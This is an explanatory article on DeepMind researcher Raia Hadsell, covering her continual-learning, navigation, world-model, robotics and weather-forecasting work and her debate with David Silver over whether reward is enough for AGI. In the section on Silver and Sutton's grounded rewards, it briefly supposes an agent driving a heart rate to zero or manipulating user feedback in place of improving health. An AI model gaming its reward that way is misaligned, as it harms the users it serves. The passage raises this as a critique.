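# Raia Hadsell on the path to AGI and the responsibilities of AI researchers

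## Raia Hadsell's career, research and role at Google DeepMind

Raia Hadsell is a computer scientist and a vice president of research at Google DeepMind. She co-leads its Frontier AI unit, a research division that tries to turn new ideas into future products and technologies. Researchers know her best for her work on continual learning, which aims to teach a neural network new tasks without erasing what it learned from earlier ones, and for related work on robots and navigation. She has also often spoken publicly about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the duties of the people building it.

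AGI usually means AI that can do the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do, but some definitions are much stricter than others. In January 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI means a system with every cognitive capability that humans have, including the ability to invent a new theory of physics or a new genre of art. He thought such a system was five to ten years away.

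### From Reed College to the Frontier AI unit

According to MIT Technology Review's speaker biography, *Raia Hadsell*, Hadsell studied religion and philosophy at Reed College before turning to computer science and taking a PhD at New York University with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks. There she worked on off-road robots and on Siamese networks, which use two copies of one network to judge how alike two inputs are. Her thesis, on teaching off-road robots to see further ahead, won an outstanding dissertation award in 2009. She then held a postdoctoral post at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute and a research job at SRI International before joining DeepMind in early 2014.

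An undated and apparently older biography from MIT Technology Review gives her title as Senior Director of Research and Robotics. Her present job is much bigger, though accounts of its size differ. In *How Google DeepMind is researching the next Frontier of AI for Gemini*, Hadsell (2026) told an audience of engineers that she helps lead about 1,200 scientists and engineers in 10 labs. Air Street Press' *The case for intelligence beyond language* (2026), an account of a talk she gave that June, puts the Frontier AI unit at roughly a thousand people working on about a hundred projects. Rounding may explain the difference. By her recollection, the whole company had only 30 to 40 people when she joined.

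On 5 August 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took over daily operations. In his message to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, put Kavukcuoglu in charge of "Frontier AI research" and the development of Gemini, Google's family of AI models. That presumably includes Hadsell's unit. Kavukcuoglu has worked with Hadsell for years and coauthored several of the papers described below, including those on progressive networks and city navigation. But he takes over under commercial pressure. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, he made delivering the Gemini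 roadmap his primary focus. That could affect a unit that does long-term research, but it is too early to tell whether it has.

Hadsell most likely still co-leads the unit. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned her, and there seems to have been no announcement of a new post for her. She was on the programme for MIT Technology Review's session *The Industrialization of Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September, eight weeks after the reshuffle. The magazine's biography describes her as co-leader of the unit, but it is undated and may predate August, so it is weak evidence.

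### Catastrophic forgetting

Hadsell became known for her research on catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses its ability to do one task when it is trained on another. A network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. A training program feeds in examples, measures the error (the "loss") and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Nothing in this procedure protects what the network learned earlier. If a network has learned task A and now receives only examples of task B, training changes whichever weights help with B, including those that A depended on, so performance on A collapses.

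A simple cure is to mix the tasks. When examples of A and B are shuffled together, the weights settle on values that work for both. But this requires keeping the data from every earlier task, and the amount stored grows with the number of tasks. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) considered that impractical for a system that must learn many things in sequence, and described the lack of algorithms for continual learning as a key barrier to AGI. Hassabis was among the authors, and Hadsell was listed last, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher.

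Kirkpatrick and colleagues based their own answer on neuroscience. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses grow and stay enlarged for months while the animal learns other things. When experimenters erased those synapses, the mouse lost the skill. The equivalent method for a neural network, which they named elastic weight consolidation (EWC), is to identify the weights that matter to task A and make them hard to change. It has a chance of working because large networks have more weights than they need. Many different settings perform equally well on task B, so one of them is probably close to the setting that training found for A.

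In practice, one first trains the network on A in the ordinary way and records the final weights, θ∗_A. Next comes an importance score F_i for each weight i. Using examples from A, one measures how sharply the log-probability of the network's output changes as that weight changes, squares the result and averages it. (Statisticians will recognise the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix.) A large F_i means that a small nudge to weight i would noticeably alter the network's behaviour on A. Then one trains on B, but instead of minimising the loss on B alone, one minimises

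L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ∗_A,i)²

where L_B(θ) is the ordinary loss on B and λ sets how much the old task counts against the new one. Each term in the sum acts like a spring that pulls a weight back towards its old value, and the springs are stiffer on the weights that matter more.

If λ = 1 and training on B moves two weights by 0.5 each, a weight with importance 10 adds ½ × 10 × 0.25 = 1.25 to the loss, while a weight with importance 0.1 adds 0.0125. The less important weight would have to move by 5, ten times as far, to add as much as the other. Training on B therefore mostly changes weights that matter little for A.

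The formula is not just a convenient guess. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of weights given the data from both tasks splits up as

log p(θ | D) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B)

The first term on the right is the loss on B with its sign flipped, and the last does not depend on the weights, so the middle term contains everything the network learned from A. Nobody can compute that term exactly for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximated it with a bell curve centred on θ∗_A, narrow for important weights and wide for unimportant ones. The logarithm of a bell curve is a quadratic, which gives the penalty. The method is limited because it treats each weight separately and measures its importance at only one point.

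Kirkpatrick and colleagues ran two sets of tests. One used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each new task, they shuffled the pixels of every image in the same random way, which kept the problem equally hard but required a different solution. With ordinary training, the network forgot the old tasks. When all weights were held equally strongly to their old values, it remembered task A fairly well but could not learn task B properly. With EWC, it learned B and still remembered A. Its error rates grew only modestly over a long series of tasks, while earlier methods had handled at most two shufflings.

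The harder test used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. A single network had to learn ten Atari video games, training on one at a time and repeatedly returning to earlier ones. Each game was worth up to 1 point, given for human-level play, so the maximum total was 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1, meaning the network never retained more than one game. It learned several with EWC, but still scored lower than ten separate networks trained on one game each. The EWC penalty was only one part of the system, which also had a module for recognising the current game, a separate short-term memory for each game and a few game-specific weights.

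Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that the shortfall likely arose because EWC underestimated the importance of some weights. When they added noise only to the weights that the Fisher scores marked as irrelevant, performance dropped, although the noise should have done no harm. They called their single-point estimate of importance "a significant weakness".

The extension to three or more tasks is also open to objection. Kirkpatrick and colleagues allowed a separate penalty for each earlier task. But the network's weights after B already reflect the pull of A, so a second penalty for moving away from A's solution arguably counts A twice. Ferenc Huszár published a note on the quadratic penalties in 2018, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues replied that the penalty is empirically valid. *Correlation of the importances of neural network weights calculated by modern methods* (2022) cites that exchange,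 along with attempts to use EWC on brain-tumour scans and sentiment analysis. The basic result has held up, at least on small problems. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) reran the comparison on shuffled and rotated digits and found that EWC cut forgetting significantly but made new tasks slightly harder to learn.

### Progressive networks

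Six months before the EWC paper, Hadsell and several of the same colleagues had tried a blunter approach. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, gave each task a network of its own, which they called a column. When training on a task ends, its column freezes for good. The next task gets a fresh column with random weights, plus lateral connections through which it can read what the old columns compute. In symbols, layer i of column k produces

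h(k, i) = f( W(k, i) h(k, i−1) + Σ_{j<k} U(k, j, i) h(j, i−1) )

where f is a simple non-linear function, W holds the column's own weights and U holds the lateral connections from earlier columns. Information flows only from old columns to new ones. Forgetting is therefore impossible by construction, and what needs testing is whether the old columns help with new tasks.

Rusu and colleagues measured this by the area under the learning curve, with the score of a network that learned the target game from scratch set at 100. Fine-tuning, the main competing method, takes a network trained on the old task and retrains all of it on the new one, which destroys the old skill.

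| Target games | Fine-tuning: mean (median) | Progressive network, two columns: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Variants of Pong | 181 (160) | 209 (169) |
| Atari games | 133 (110) | 132 (112) |
| 3D mazes | 235 (112) | 491 (115) |

The medians are close everywhere, so the high average for the mazes must come from a few tasks where old knowledge helped greatly. Extra columns raised the Atari average to 141. Progressive networks beat learning from scratch in 8 of 12 Atari targets and did worse in 2, while fine-tuning helped in 5. So progressive networks learned new games about as fast as fine-tuning did, sometimes faster, without forgetting the old ones.

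Progressive networks grow quickly as tasks are added. Every new column connects to every earlier one, so ten tasks need 45 sets of lateral connections and a hundred tasks need 4,950. Rusu and colleagues noted that the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of columns. They also found that later columns used less and less of their capacity, which suggested that pruning might limit the growth. Someone still has to tell the system which task it faces so that it can pick the right column. EWC keeps the network at a fixed size but protects old skills imperfectly, so neither method lets an agent keep learning indefinitely.

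### Navigation

Hadsell's work on navigation also separates general skill from particular knowledge. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map*, with Hadsell again as last author, Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues (2018) built a training environment from Google Street View photographs of London, Paris and New York. Each region contained 7,000 to 65,500 panoramas about 10 metres apart. The agent received an 84 by 84 pixel image and could turn or step forward. It had no map and was not given its own coordinates. A list of numbers described the destination by its closeness to fixed landmarks. In the "courier task", the agent had to get within 100 metres of a goal to collect a reward proportional to the length of the journey. It then received a new goal, and this continued for 1,000 steps. Training began with goals within 500 metres and gradually extended to goals up to 5 kilometres away.

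The agent learned to cross all three cities. To test how much it relied on memory, the researchers withheld a quarter of the destinations during training and then sent the agent to them. It missed 11% of the goals when the withheld areas were squares about 250 metres across, 20% at 500 metres and 38% at a kilometre. Even then, it covered half the distance in about the usual time. It seems to have headed in roughly the right direction and lost its way near the end.

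The transfer experiment matters more for Hadsell's larger programme. The agent had a separate memory pathway for each district but used one set of weights for vision and general movement. Mirowski and colleagues trained it on four districts of Manhattan, froze the shared parts, and trained only a new pathway for Wall Street. It did about as well there as an agent trained on all five districts together, and only slightly worse than one trained on Wall Street alone. They presented this as a step towards continual learning. Similarly, a visitor to a new city has to learn new landmarks, but not how to see or walk. However, the agent's city was made of still photographs, with no moving traffic or people, and the agent jumped from one panorama to the next.

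Hadsell also co-authored another 2018 paper, published in *Nature* by Andrea Banino and colleagues, on navigation. Rats and mice have "grid cells", neurons that fire at regularly spaced points as the animal moves about. May-Britt and Edvard Moser shared a Nobel Prize in 2014 for discovering them. Banino and colleagues trained a network to keep track of its position from its own speed and turning, and some of its units developed grid-like patterns that nobody had designed in. Agents that used this network could head straight for a goal and take shortcuts. Whereas EWC applied an idea from neuroscience to AI, this work used an artificial network to lend support to a theory about the brain.

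### Continual learning in late 2026

The language models that have since come to dominate AI mostly avoided this problem. They train on enormous amounts of text, usually by learning to predict the next piece of it, with all subjects mixed together. This is the shuffling remedy described earlier, at a scale Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not have in mind. The weights normally stay fixed after training, even when a model searches the web and uses what it finds for the rest of a conversation. Kantrowitz compared this to a goldfish's memory when he raised the problem with Hassabis.

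Hassabis agreed that it was a problem. He cited AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as evidence that a system can keep building on what it has learned, but only in narrow domains far tidier than the real world. He called Google's new personalisation features "baby steps" and wanted a method that changes the model itself over time, rather than just giving the model a user's data. That, he said, "has not been cracked yet". He thought AGI probably still needs one or two breakthroughs, including continual learning, but that scaling up existing methods might be enough.

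The goal is also harder now than in 2016. EWC and progressive networks deal with a sequence of fairly distinct tasks, each with a clear measure of success. A model that learns from daily use would get no such sequence and would have to pick out what is worth keeping from a stream of conversations.

In July 2026 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, left John Carmack's company Keen to start his own laboratory. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that it aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. People rarely start laboratories to work on problems that are already solved, so continual learning was probably still an open problem last summer. Researchers may have made progress since then, or in models that companies have not released.

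In 2016, Hadsell put her name to the claim that AGI depends on continual learning, and a decade later Hassabis was still making a similar claim. Her own focus seems to have shifted, since the published accounts of her two 2026 talks are about embeddings, weather forecasting, simulated worlds and robots.

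## How she expects general AI to be reached

In a February 2022 episode of DeepMind's podcast, Hadsell, then the company's director of robotics, expressed doubts that reinforcement learning alone could lead to AGI. Her colleague David Silver, known for DeepMind's game-playing programs, believed it could. According to the transcript in *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI*, Hadsell's usual question was "where do we get that reward from". She said that rewards are hard to design, and that it is hard to imagine a single reward so all-consuming that it would drive an agent to learn everything else.

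Hadsell does not seem to have published a full theory of how AGI will arrive. One has to infer her view from that remark, a 2024 keynote and two 2026 talks. Over those four years, her focus shifted from what an agent should be rewarded for to what kind of world it should learn in.

### The reward dispute

Silver was defending a paper he had written with three colleagues. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, start from the standard set-up of reinforcement learning. At each step, an agent receives an observation and picks an action based on everything it has seen and done so far. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent's decision-making (its own body included), responds with the next observation. Part of that observation is a reward, a single number that measures immediate progress towards a goal. The agent tries to make some running total of rewards as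 large as possible, for instance the discounted sum

R_1 + γR_2 + γ²R_3 + …

where R_1 is the first reward, R_2 the second and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Silver and colleagues proposed that perception, language, social skill and the other abilities that make up intelligence will arise as by-products when an agent pursues one simple reward in a complicated enough world. For example, a squirrel only needs to avoid hunger, but to do so it has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location. This is a much stronger claim than saying that a designer can, in principle, produce any behaviour by rewarding it directly, such as by rewarding an agent for every grammatical sentence.

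"Reward is Enough" gives the example of an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, invent quarrying machines and eventually found a pebble-collecting corporation. The paper's real-world evidence comes mostly from games. AlphaZero received no reward until the end of a game of Go, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From that reward alone it learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems.

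So Silver could reply to Hadsell that if a difficult world forces an agent to become clever, the reward can be simple. He said on the podcast that "maybe we can put almost any reward into the system" and amazing things will happen if the environment is complex enough. He was content for different AIs to have different goals, such as controlling satellites or winning at chess. He admitted that this was a hypothesis and that suitable learning algorithms might not exist, but thought the goal was worth trying very hard to reach.

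Hadsell's objection can be made stronger than she made it. An untrained agent acts more or less at random. If it chooses among ten actions at each step and must get twenty steps right in a row to pick up its first pebble, it will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, and until then it has no reward to learn from. If pebbles are lying everywhere, the agent can do quite well by picking up whatever is nearby, and may stop improving long before it has any use for language. It is hard to design a reward that the agent can get early enough to start learning but that still requires it to improve for years afterwards.

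AlphaZero avoids both problems because it learns games by playing against itself, so its opponent is always about as good as it is. Even a very weak player wins roughly half the time, and the task gets harder as the player improves, whereas the difficulty of a pebble beach doesn't adjust to the learner's skill.

Silver and colleagues anticipated some of this. They offered no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they wrote that learning over long or endless stretches of experience is impossible without feedback along the way. They answered that an agent can learn from more than its reward, by predicting what it will observe next, estimating how much reward a situation is likely to lead to, and watching other agents. This is reasonable, but it makes the slogan less dramatic, since the agent then learns much through prediction and imitation.

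Others shared Hadsell's doubts. TNW's *DeepMind: Reward may NOT be enough for AGI* (2022) listed her among the sceptics and reported that Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, suspected that reinforcement learning would have to be combined with other algorithms. Even Doina Precup, one of Silver's three co-authors, doubted that reward alone would be enough. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the hypothesis so vague that it was almost meaningless. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues objected to reducing every goal to one number. Silver and colleagues had already argued that one number can represent a weighted mix of goals, but someone still has to choose the weights, which leads back to Hadsell's question.

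### Silver's later answer

By April 2025 Silver had an answer to that question. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) proposed that agents should draw their rewards from measurable facts about the world, such as exam results, heart rate, energy use or carbon dioxide levels. They call these rewards "grounded" and contrast them with the usual practice of asking a person whether an AI's answer looks good. A rater who judges a cake recipe by reading it will miss good ideas that look odd on paper, so someone who eats the cake is a better guide.

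The user sets the goal, and a neural network turns it into a reward. One can write the scheme as

r_t = f_φ(e_t, u_t)

where e_t stands for signals from the environment, u_t for what the user has said or done, and φ for the adjustable weights of the reward network. Training then runs at two levels. The agent learns whatever behaviour earns the most r, and the system adjusts φ whenever the user's feedback suggests that r is measuring the wrong thing. Someone who wants to get fitter might start with a reward based on resting heart rate. If they later complain of anxiety, the network adds that to the mix. A little human feedback could in this way steer a great deal of independent learning.

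Hannah Fry, who presents the podcast, pointed out to Silver that month that the surest way to minimise a resting heart rate is to bring it to zero. Silver replied that people would signal their distress and the system would change course, but added, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers." His reply works for slow, reversible mistakes, but not if the harm comes before the complaint, or if the agent finds it easier to influence the feedback than to improve anyone's health. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a post on a personal blog, similarly criticises Silver and Sutton for not explaining which observations should become rewards or which should take priority when two of them conflict.

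Silver had come to agree with Hadsell only in part. He and Sutton conceded that a single fixed signal does not seem to give people a general-purpose AI that they can steer, but they still cited the argument that one signal might be enough to produce broad intelligence. Hadsell had asked how one reward could drive an agent to learn everything, and she and Silver still disagreed on that point.

The best evidence for Silver's side since then comes from mathematics. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It became the first AI to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver (2025) added another example, DiscoRL, in the abstract of a November 2025 talk, *The Era of Experience*. DiscoRL discovered better reinforcement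 learning algorithms than any that people had designed. But Hadsell's question is unusually easy to answer in mathematics, because the proof checker supplies a reliable reward with almost no effort. AlphaProof also started from human proofs, so it does not show that reward alone would have been enough.

A clean test would put an agent with no human data into a rich world, give it a simple reward such as collecting pebbles, and see whether language and long-term planning appear, then repeat the run with unrelated rewards. If Silver was right in 2022, similar abilities should emerge each time. If Hadsell was right, most runs should stall until somebody tunes the reward. Only success would settle the question, because Silver and colleagues allowed for algorithms that nobody has discovered yet, so the complaint about vagueness has some force here. The 2025 proposal is easier to test. Researchers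 could let an agent pursue its self-made fitness reward for a year and compare the score with medical measurements that the agent never saw. If the score kept rising while the patient's health did not improve, the scheme would have failed.

Silver's start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, may soon pay for experiments of this kind. It aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems, and investors value it at $5 billion, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*.

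### The 2024 keynote

Hadsell gave a broader account of her views in a keynote at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, in Vienna. ICLR's abstract for the talk, *Learning through AI's winters and springs*, promised "unexpected truths on the road to AGI" and stated that the field had not yet reached the limit of what scaling could bring. In the biography printed with it, Hadsell (2024) wrote that she led teams working on open questions "that today's techniques cannot answer". She expected bigger models to keep improving but some problems to need new ideas.

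Jens Brandt, a PhD student who attended the talk, reported in *ICLR 2024 Review* that Hadsell said the heyday of reinforcement learning was over, because learning from scratch is extremely difficult and the results did not generalise well enough. This was a stronger verdict than her 2022 remark. Within a year, reinforcement learning was again producing some of the field's most striking results, but in systems that had first learned from human data. Silver and Sutton point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose language model developed advanced problem-solving strategies when given the right incentives. Hadsell's judgement has so far held up for learning from scratch, but not for reinforcement learning in general.

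She also asked whether the future belongs to "monoliths" (single huge models) or "multitudes" (many models that work together). Brandt reports that she stressed the advantage of being able to train multitudes on scattered and dissimilar hardware. She gave two DeepMind methods as examples. In DiLoCo, separate clusters of computers train copies of a model and only occasionally combine their results. DiPaCo divides a model into modules, and each group of machines trains only one route through them. At least in Brandt's summary, her argument was about engineering, and she gave no reason to think that a multitude would be more intelligent than a monolith of the same size.

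Brandt writes that Hadsell saw the best chance of progress in deploying many agents in the real world, because reality is much more complex and noisier than any simulator. But two years later, she was arguing for training agents in artificial worlds.

### Better worlds for better agents

By 2026 Hadsell's central claim about agents was that they improve when their environments do. According to Air Street Press's summary of her June talk, an environment should be rich enough to keep producing new situations to learn from. An agent that has mastered an Atari game has nothing left to learn from it. DeepMind's earlier agents trained in a series of limited environments, including Atari, Go, StarCraft and MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots, and people had to build each one. Hadsell told her audience of engineers that the question had widened over time from how to train an agent to how to give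 it an almost unlimited supply of environments.

Silver would agree with much of this. His argument depends on a rich environment, and in *Reward is enough* he and his colleagues declined to say which environment would be best. Hadsell has in effect been working on that question.

For this, DeepMind uses a world model, which generates the next image from the images so far and the player's latest action, then adds that image to the history and repeats. The model has to learn how gravity works or what is behind a door from its training data, because nobody writes rules for them, and it can get them wrong.

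Genie 1, which DeepMind trained in 2023 and published in 2024, produced two-dimensional platform games in the style of early Nintendo titles. The player could move left and right and jump. The worlds were varied but lasted only a few seconds, which is too short for an agent to learn anything that requires planning.

Genie 2 moved to three dimensions. It used latent diffusion, which starts with random noise in a compressed version of the image and cleans it up in steps. Its worlds responded to the player, but too slowly for real-time play, and they still looked artificial.

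Genie 3 runs in real time. A user types a description and gets a world to walk, ski or fly through. *Frontier AI and the Future of Intelligence* (2026), a set of notes on Hadsell's talk to engineers, lists its output as 720p at 24 frames a second, which leaves about 42 milliseconds to produce each frame. The user can also change the world while inside it by typing new instructions.

Remembering places that are out of view is the hardest task for such a model. Hadsell demonstrated this kind of memory in a world made of origami, where she played a lizard. She ran in one direction for a minute, came back, and found the starting point as she had left it. At 24 frames a second, the model had generated about 1,440 images on the way out alone. In another demonstration, an aircraft bounced off a large structure and flew away, and the structure was still there when the aircraft returned.

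Genie 3's memory lasts for a few minutes. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn from streams of experience lasting months or years, such as a tutor that follows a student's progress in a language. Genie 3 cannot yet keep a world consistent for an afternoon, so it is better suited to teaching many short skills than patience or long-term planning.

Accuracy is a separate problem. When Hadsell asked for a country lane in Kent in the rain, Genie 3 added puddles and a pair of yellow boots that she was fairly sure she did not own. Plausible inventions are enough for a game, but an agent that learns how mud behaves from them may learn something false. In May 2026 DeepMind tied Genie more closely to real places by turning a Street View panorama into a short video and using it as the opening frames of a world. Users could walk across the Golden Gate Bridge and then dive under it while the bridge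 kept its shape. Unlike the Street View cities of the 2018 navigation work, such a world lets an agent move freely, but the model still generates everything beyond the original photograph and may get it wrong.

Richard Sutton rejects the approach altogether. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Khurram Javed, the co-founder of his new laboratory, call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its picture of the world by acting in it. Hadsell said something similar in 2024. She may have changed her mind because the technology changed. At the time of her keynote, the published version of Genie could sustain a world for only seconds. A model trained on large amounts of video also captures some of the real-world complexity that hand-built simulators leave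 out. That answers part of Sutton's objection, but a world model still cannot teach an agent about anything missing from its training data.

A generated world also does not come with a reward. Genie can generate a kitchen, but something else has to judge whether the agent has cleaned it. So the question Hadsell asked Silver in 2022 also applies to her own programme.

### Robots with a brain and a spine

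Robotics is the most practical test of Hadsell's argument about worlds. She has worked on robots for more than a decade and says the field is hard because hardware, software and understanding all have to work together. The goal is a general-purpose machine that can take on any task a person can do.

Air Street Press reports that DeepMind divides the problem between two models, which Hadsell compared to a brain and a spine. The brain, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, is a version of Gemini tuned for spatial understanding and the use of software tools. It works out what is in a scene and what to do about it. The spine, a vision-language-action model, turns camera images and the brain's instructions into movements. The division makes sense because a robot that is losing its grip on a glass has to react at once, whereas a plan for clearing the table can take a few seconds.

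A task with Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot showed why the model acting as a robot's brain needs more than good vision. To read a small pressure gauge or similar dial, the model had to call a tool that magnified the image and then reason about what the needle's position meant.

The spine's main problem is a shortage of data. A journalist who had visited Hadsell's laboratory wrote in UnHerd that an AI can learn from billions of pictures, but a robot would need centuries to pick up a cup billions of times. At ten seconds an attempt, a billion attempts would take about 317 years.

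Hadsell described several ways around this. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot through a task while it records everything. The data are good but expensive, and they cover only the tasks someone has demonstrated. Simulators such as MuJoCo are cheap to run, but someone has to build the scenes. The most desirable option would be to learn directly from internet videos, which exist in huge numbers and show people doing almost everything, but a video of someone tying a shoelace doesn't record the signals that moved the fingers.

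World models are another source of training data, because they can generate new examples of a robot handling objects, and DeepMind can train the spine on them. Hadsell said that one cannot tell the real robot logs from the simulated ones. Air Street Press gives no experiment or error rate to support this, so it is best treated as an expert's impression. Even if she is right, logs that look real to people may not be good for training, because a robot has to learn what follows from each command. A generated video in which a gripper closes on an egg with slightly too much force could look perfect and still teach the robot to break eggs. A stronger test would be to train one robot on real logs and an identical one on the same number of generated logs, then compare how they handle real objects.

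Hadsell also hopes for transfer between robots, where data from one machine helps train another with different arms or hands. Each laboratory's recordings would then be useful to all the others. She said that the improvement comes "for free", although someone still has to collect the data on the first robot. The idea continues her earlier research, in which a city navigation agent kept its general skills and learned only the details of a new district.

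### No date for AGI

Hadsell does not appear to have publicly forecast when AGI will arrive. Legg said on the 2022 podcast that he had long seen about a 50-50 chance of AGI somewhere around 2030. In May 2026, Hassabis told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*) that he still broadly expected it around 2030 and now saw 2029 as possible, slightly sooner than the five to ten years he had estimated in January.

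## Her case for AI research beyond language

Hadsell's interest in generated worlds and robots reflects her wider argument that a large model trained on enough data from a complex system will learn the patterns of that system. Such systems include language, the weather, living things and physical movement. According to Air Street Press, she told the June summit that this was the most important thing DeepMind had learned, and that giving language almost all of the field's attention is a waste.

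The strong word "waste" comes from an investor's summary of its own event. Hadsell sounded milder in her April talk to engineers, where she presented three projects outside language as companions to language models and ended by recommending a colleague's talk on Gemma 4, one of Google's language models.

Hadsell makes a scientific claim and a separate claim about priorities. A network might learn to forecast the weather very well even if building it isn't the best use of a laboratory's time.

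### Root nodes

Hadsell told the engineers that she looks for "root nodes", problems that, once solved, would make many other things possible. Better weather forecasts, for example, help people prepare for storms, run wind farms and plan for heatwaves. Outside partners help find these problems and apply the results. The weather work began when a scientist at the UK Met Office asked her whether AI could predict rainfall better than physics-based models. She took the question back to DeepMind, where it looked manageable because four decades of global weather data existed.

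She treats this choice as part of a researcher's responsibility. She argues that if the aim is to build AI for humanity's benefit, researchers have to pick problems worth solving as well as make their systems safe. Cyclone forecasting easily qualifies, since cyclones have killed more than 700,000 people in the past 50 years, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). But Hadsell does not seem to have explained how to compare root nodes, and it is hard to know in advance how many uses a solution will have.

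### From one forecast to many

Conventional forecasters use supercomputers to solve the equations that govern the atmosphere. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a neural network on 39 years of past weather. The network takes the state of the global atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts its state six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as the current state for the next round, and 40 rounds make a ten-day forecast.

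Each snapshot covers the globe with about a million points, roughly 28 km apart at the equator. Each point has five values for the surface and six for each of 37 levels of the atmosphere, or 227 in total. Hadsell told the engineers that GraphCast forecasts about 100 variables up to 15 days ahead. She may have been thinking of its successor, GenCast, which forecasts 15 days ahead and has 84 variables at each point.

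GraphCast uses each prediction as input for the next, so errors can build up. Lam and colleagues therefore trained it on gradually longer chains of predictions, up to three days. It beat the best single forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time.

However, Lam and colleagues trained and scored GraphCast by squared error, which favors hedged forecasts. If a storm is equally likely to pass east or west of a city, the forecast with the lowest expected error shows a fainter storm spread across both paths, and GraphCast's long-range forecasts do become blurry. To test whether this blurring explained GraphCast's better scores, they blurred both models' forecasts by whatever amount most improved their scores. GraphCast still scored better on 88% of the comparisons.

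Hadsell's most striking example is Hurricane Lee, which reached Nova Scotia in September 2023, although she placed it in late 2024. She said GraphCast gave accurate guidance on its landfall nine days ahead, compared with six days for the best physics-based models. Three more days would make a real difference to an evacuation. But Lee is a single storm that DeepMind picked after the event. Across storms from 2018 to 2021, Lam and colleagues found that GraphCast had a statistically significant advantage in tracking cyclones only between 18 hours and 4.75 days ahead, so Lee is weak evidence about nine-day forecasts in general.

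*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) dealt with the blur by producing many sharp forecasts instead of one average. Like Genie 2, GenCast is a diffusion model. It starts with random noise and uses the two latest snapshots of the atmosphere to refine that noise into a plausible picture of the atmosphere 12 hours later. Repeating this step 30 times produces a 15-day forecast. Different noise produces a different forecast, and a set of these forecasts is called an ensemble.

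An ensemble helps people decide what to do about unlikely dangers. Suppose preparing a city for a heatwave costs a twentieth of the damage the heatwave would do if the city were unprepared. Preparing is then worth the money whenever the chance of a heatwave is above 5%. If three of the ensemble's 50 forecasts show a heatwave, the estimated chance is 6% and the city should prepare, even though the average forecast looks unremarkable.

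Hadsell said that GenCast beat the European Centre's ensemble, ENS, in 97% of about 1,300 comparisons. The published figure is 97.2% of 1,320, on weather from 2019, a year not included in GenCast's training data. (The 2023 preprint gave 97.4%.) This is the share of combinations of variable, altitude and lead time on which GenCast scored better than ENS, sometimes by a small margin, not the share of its forecasts that were right. The researchers left rain, the subject of the Met Office scientist's question, out of the headline comparisons for both GraphCast and GenCast because they did not trust the rainfall records.

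GenCast takes about eight minutes to make a single forecast on one of Google's AI chips. Fifty forecasts would take one chip nearly seven hours, although many chips can share the work. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*, acknowledges that repeated clean-up steps increase the computation needed to run a diffusion model.

### Training on cyclones

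The next model, the Functional Generative Network (FGN), produces varied forecasts with less computation. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*. At each step, FGN draws 32 random numbers and uses them to alter the network's internal settings slightly, so every draw in effect produces a slightly different forecaster. The researchers also trained four networks from different starting points, in case any one of them had learned something wrong. Because FGN needs only one pass per step, it makes a 15-day forecast in just under a minute.

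During training, FGN makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, of each quantity, and the training program compares them with the true value y:

score = ½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

A lower score is better. If the wind reaches 30 knots and both forecasts are 25, the score is 5. If the forecasts are 25 and 35, the average error is still 5, but the second term cancels it and the score is 0. The network therefore scores better if it varies its forecasts when the outcome is uncertain. Wild guesses score badly because two of them will often be far too high or far too low together.

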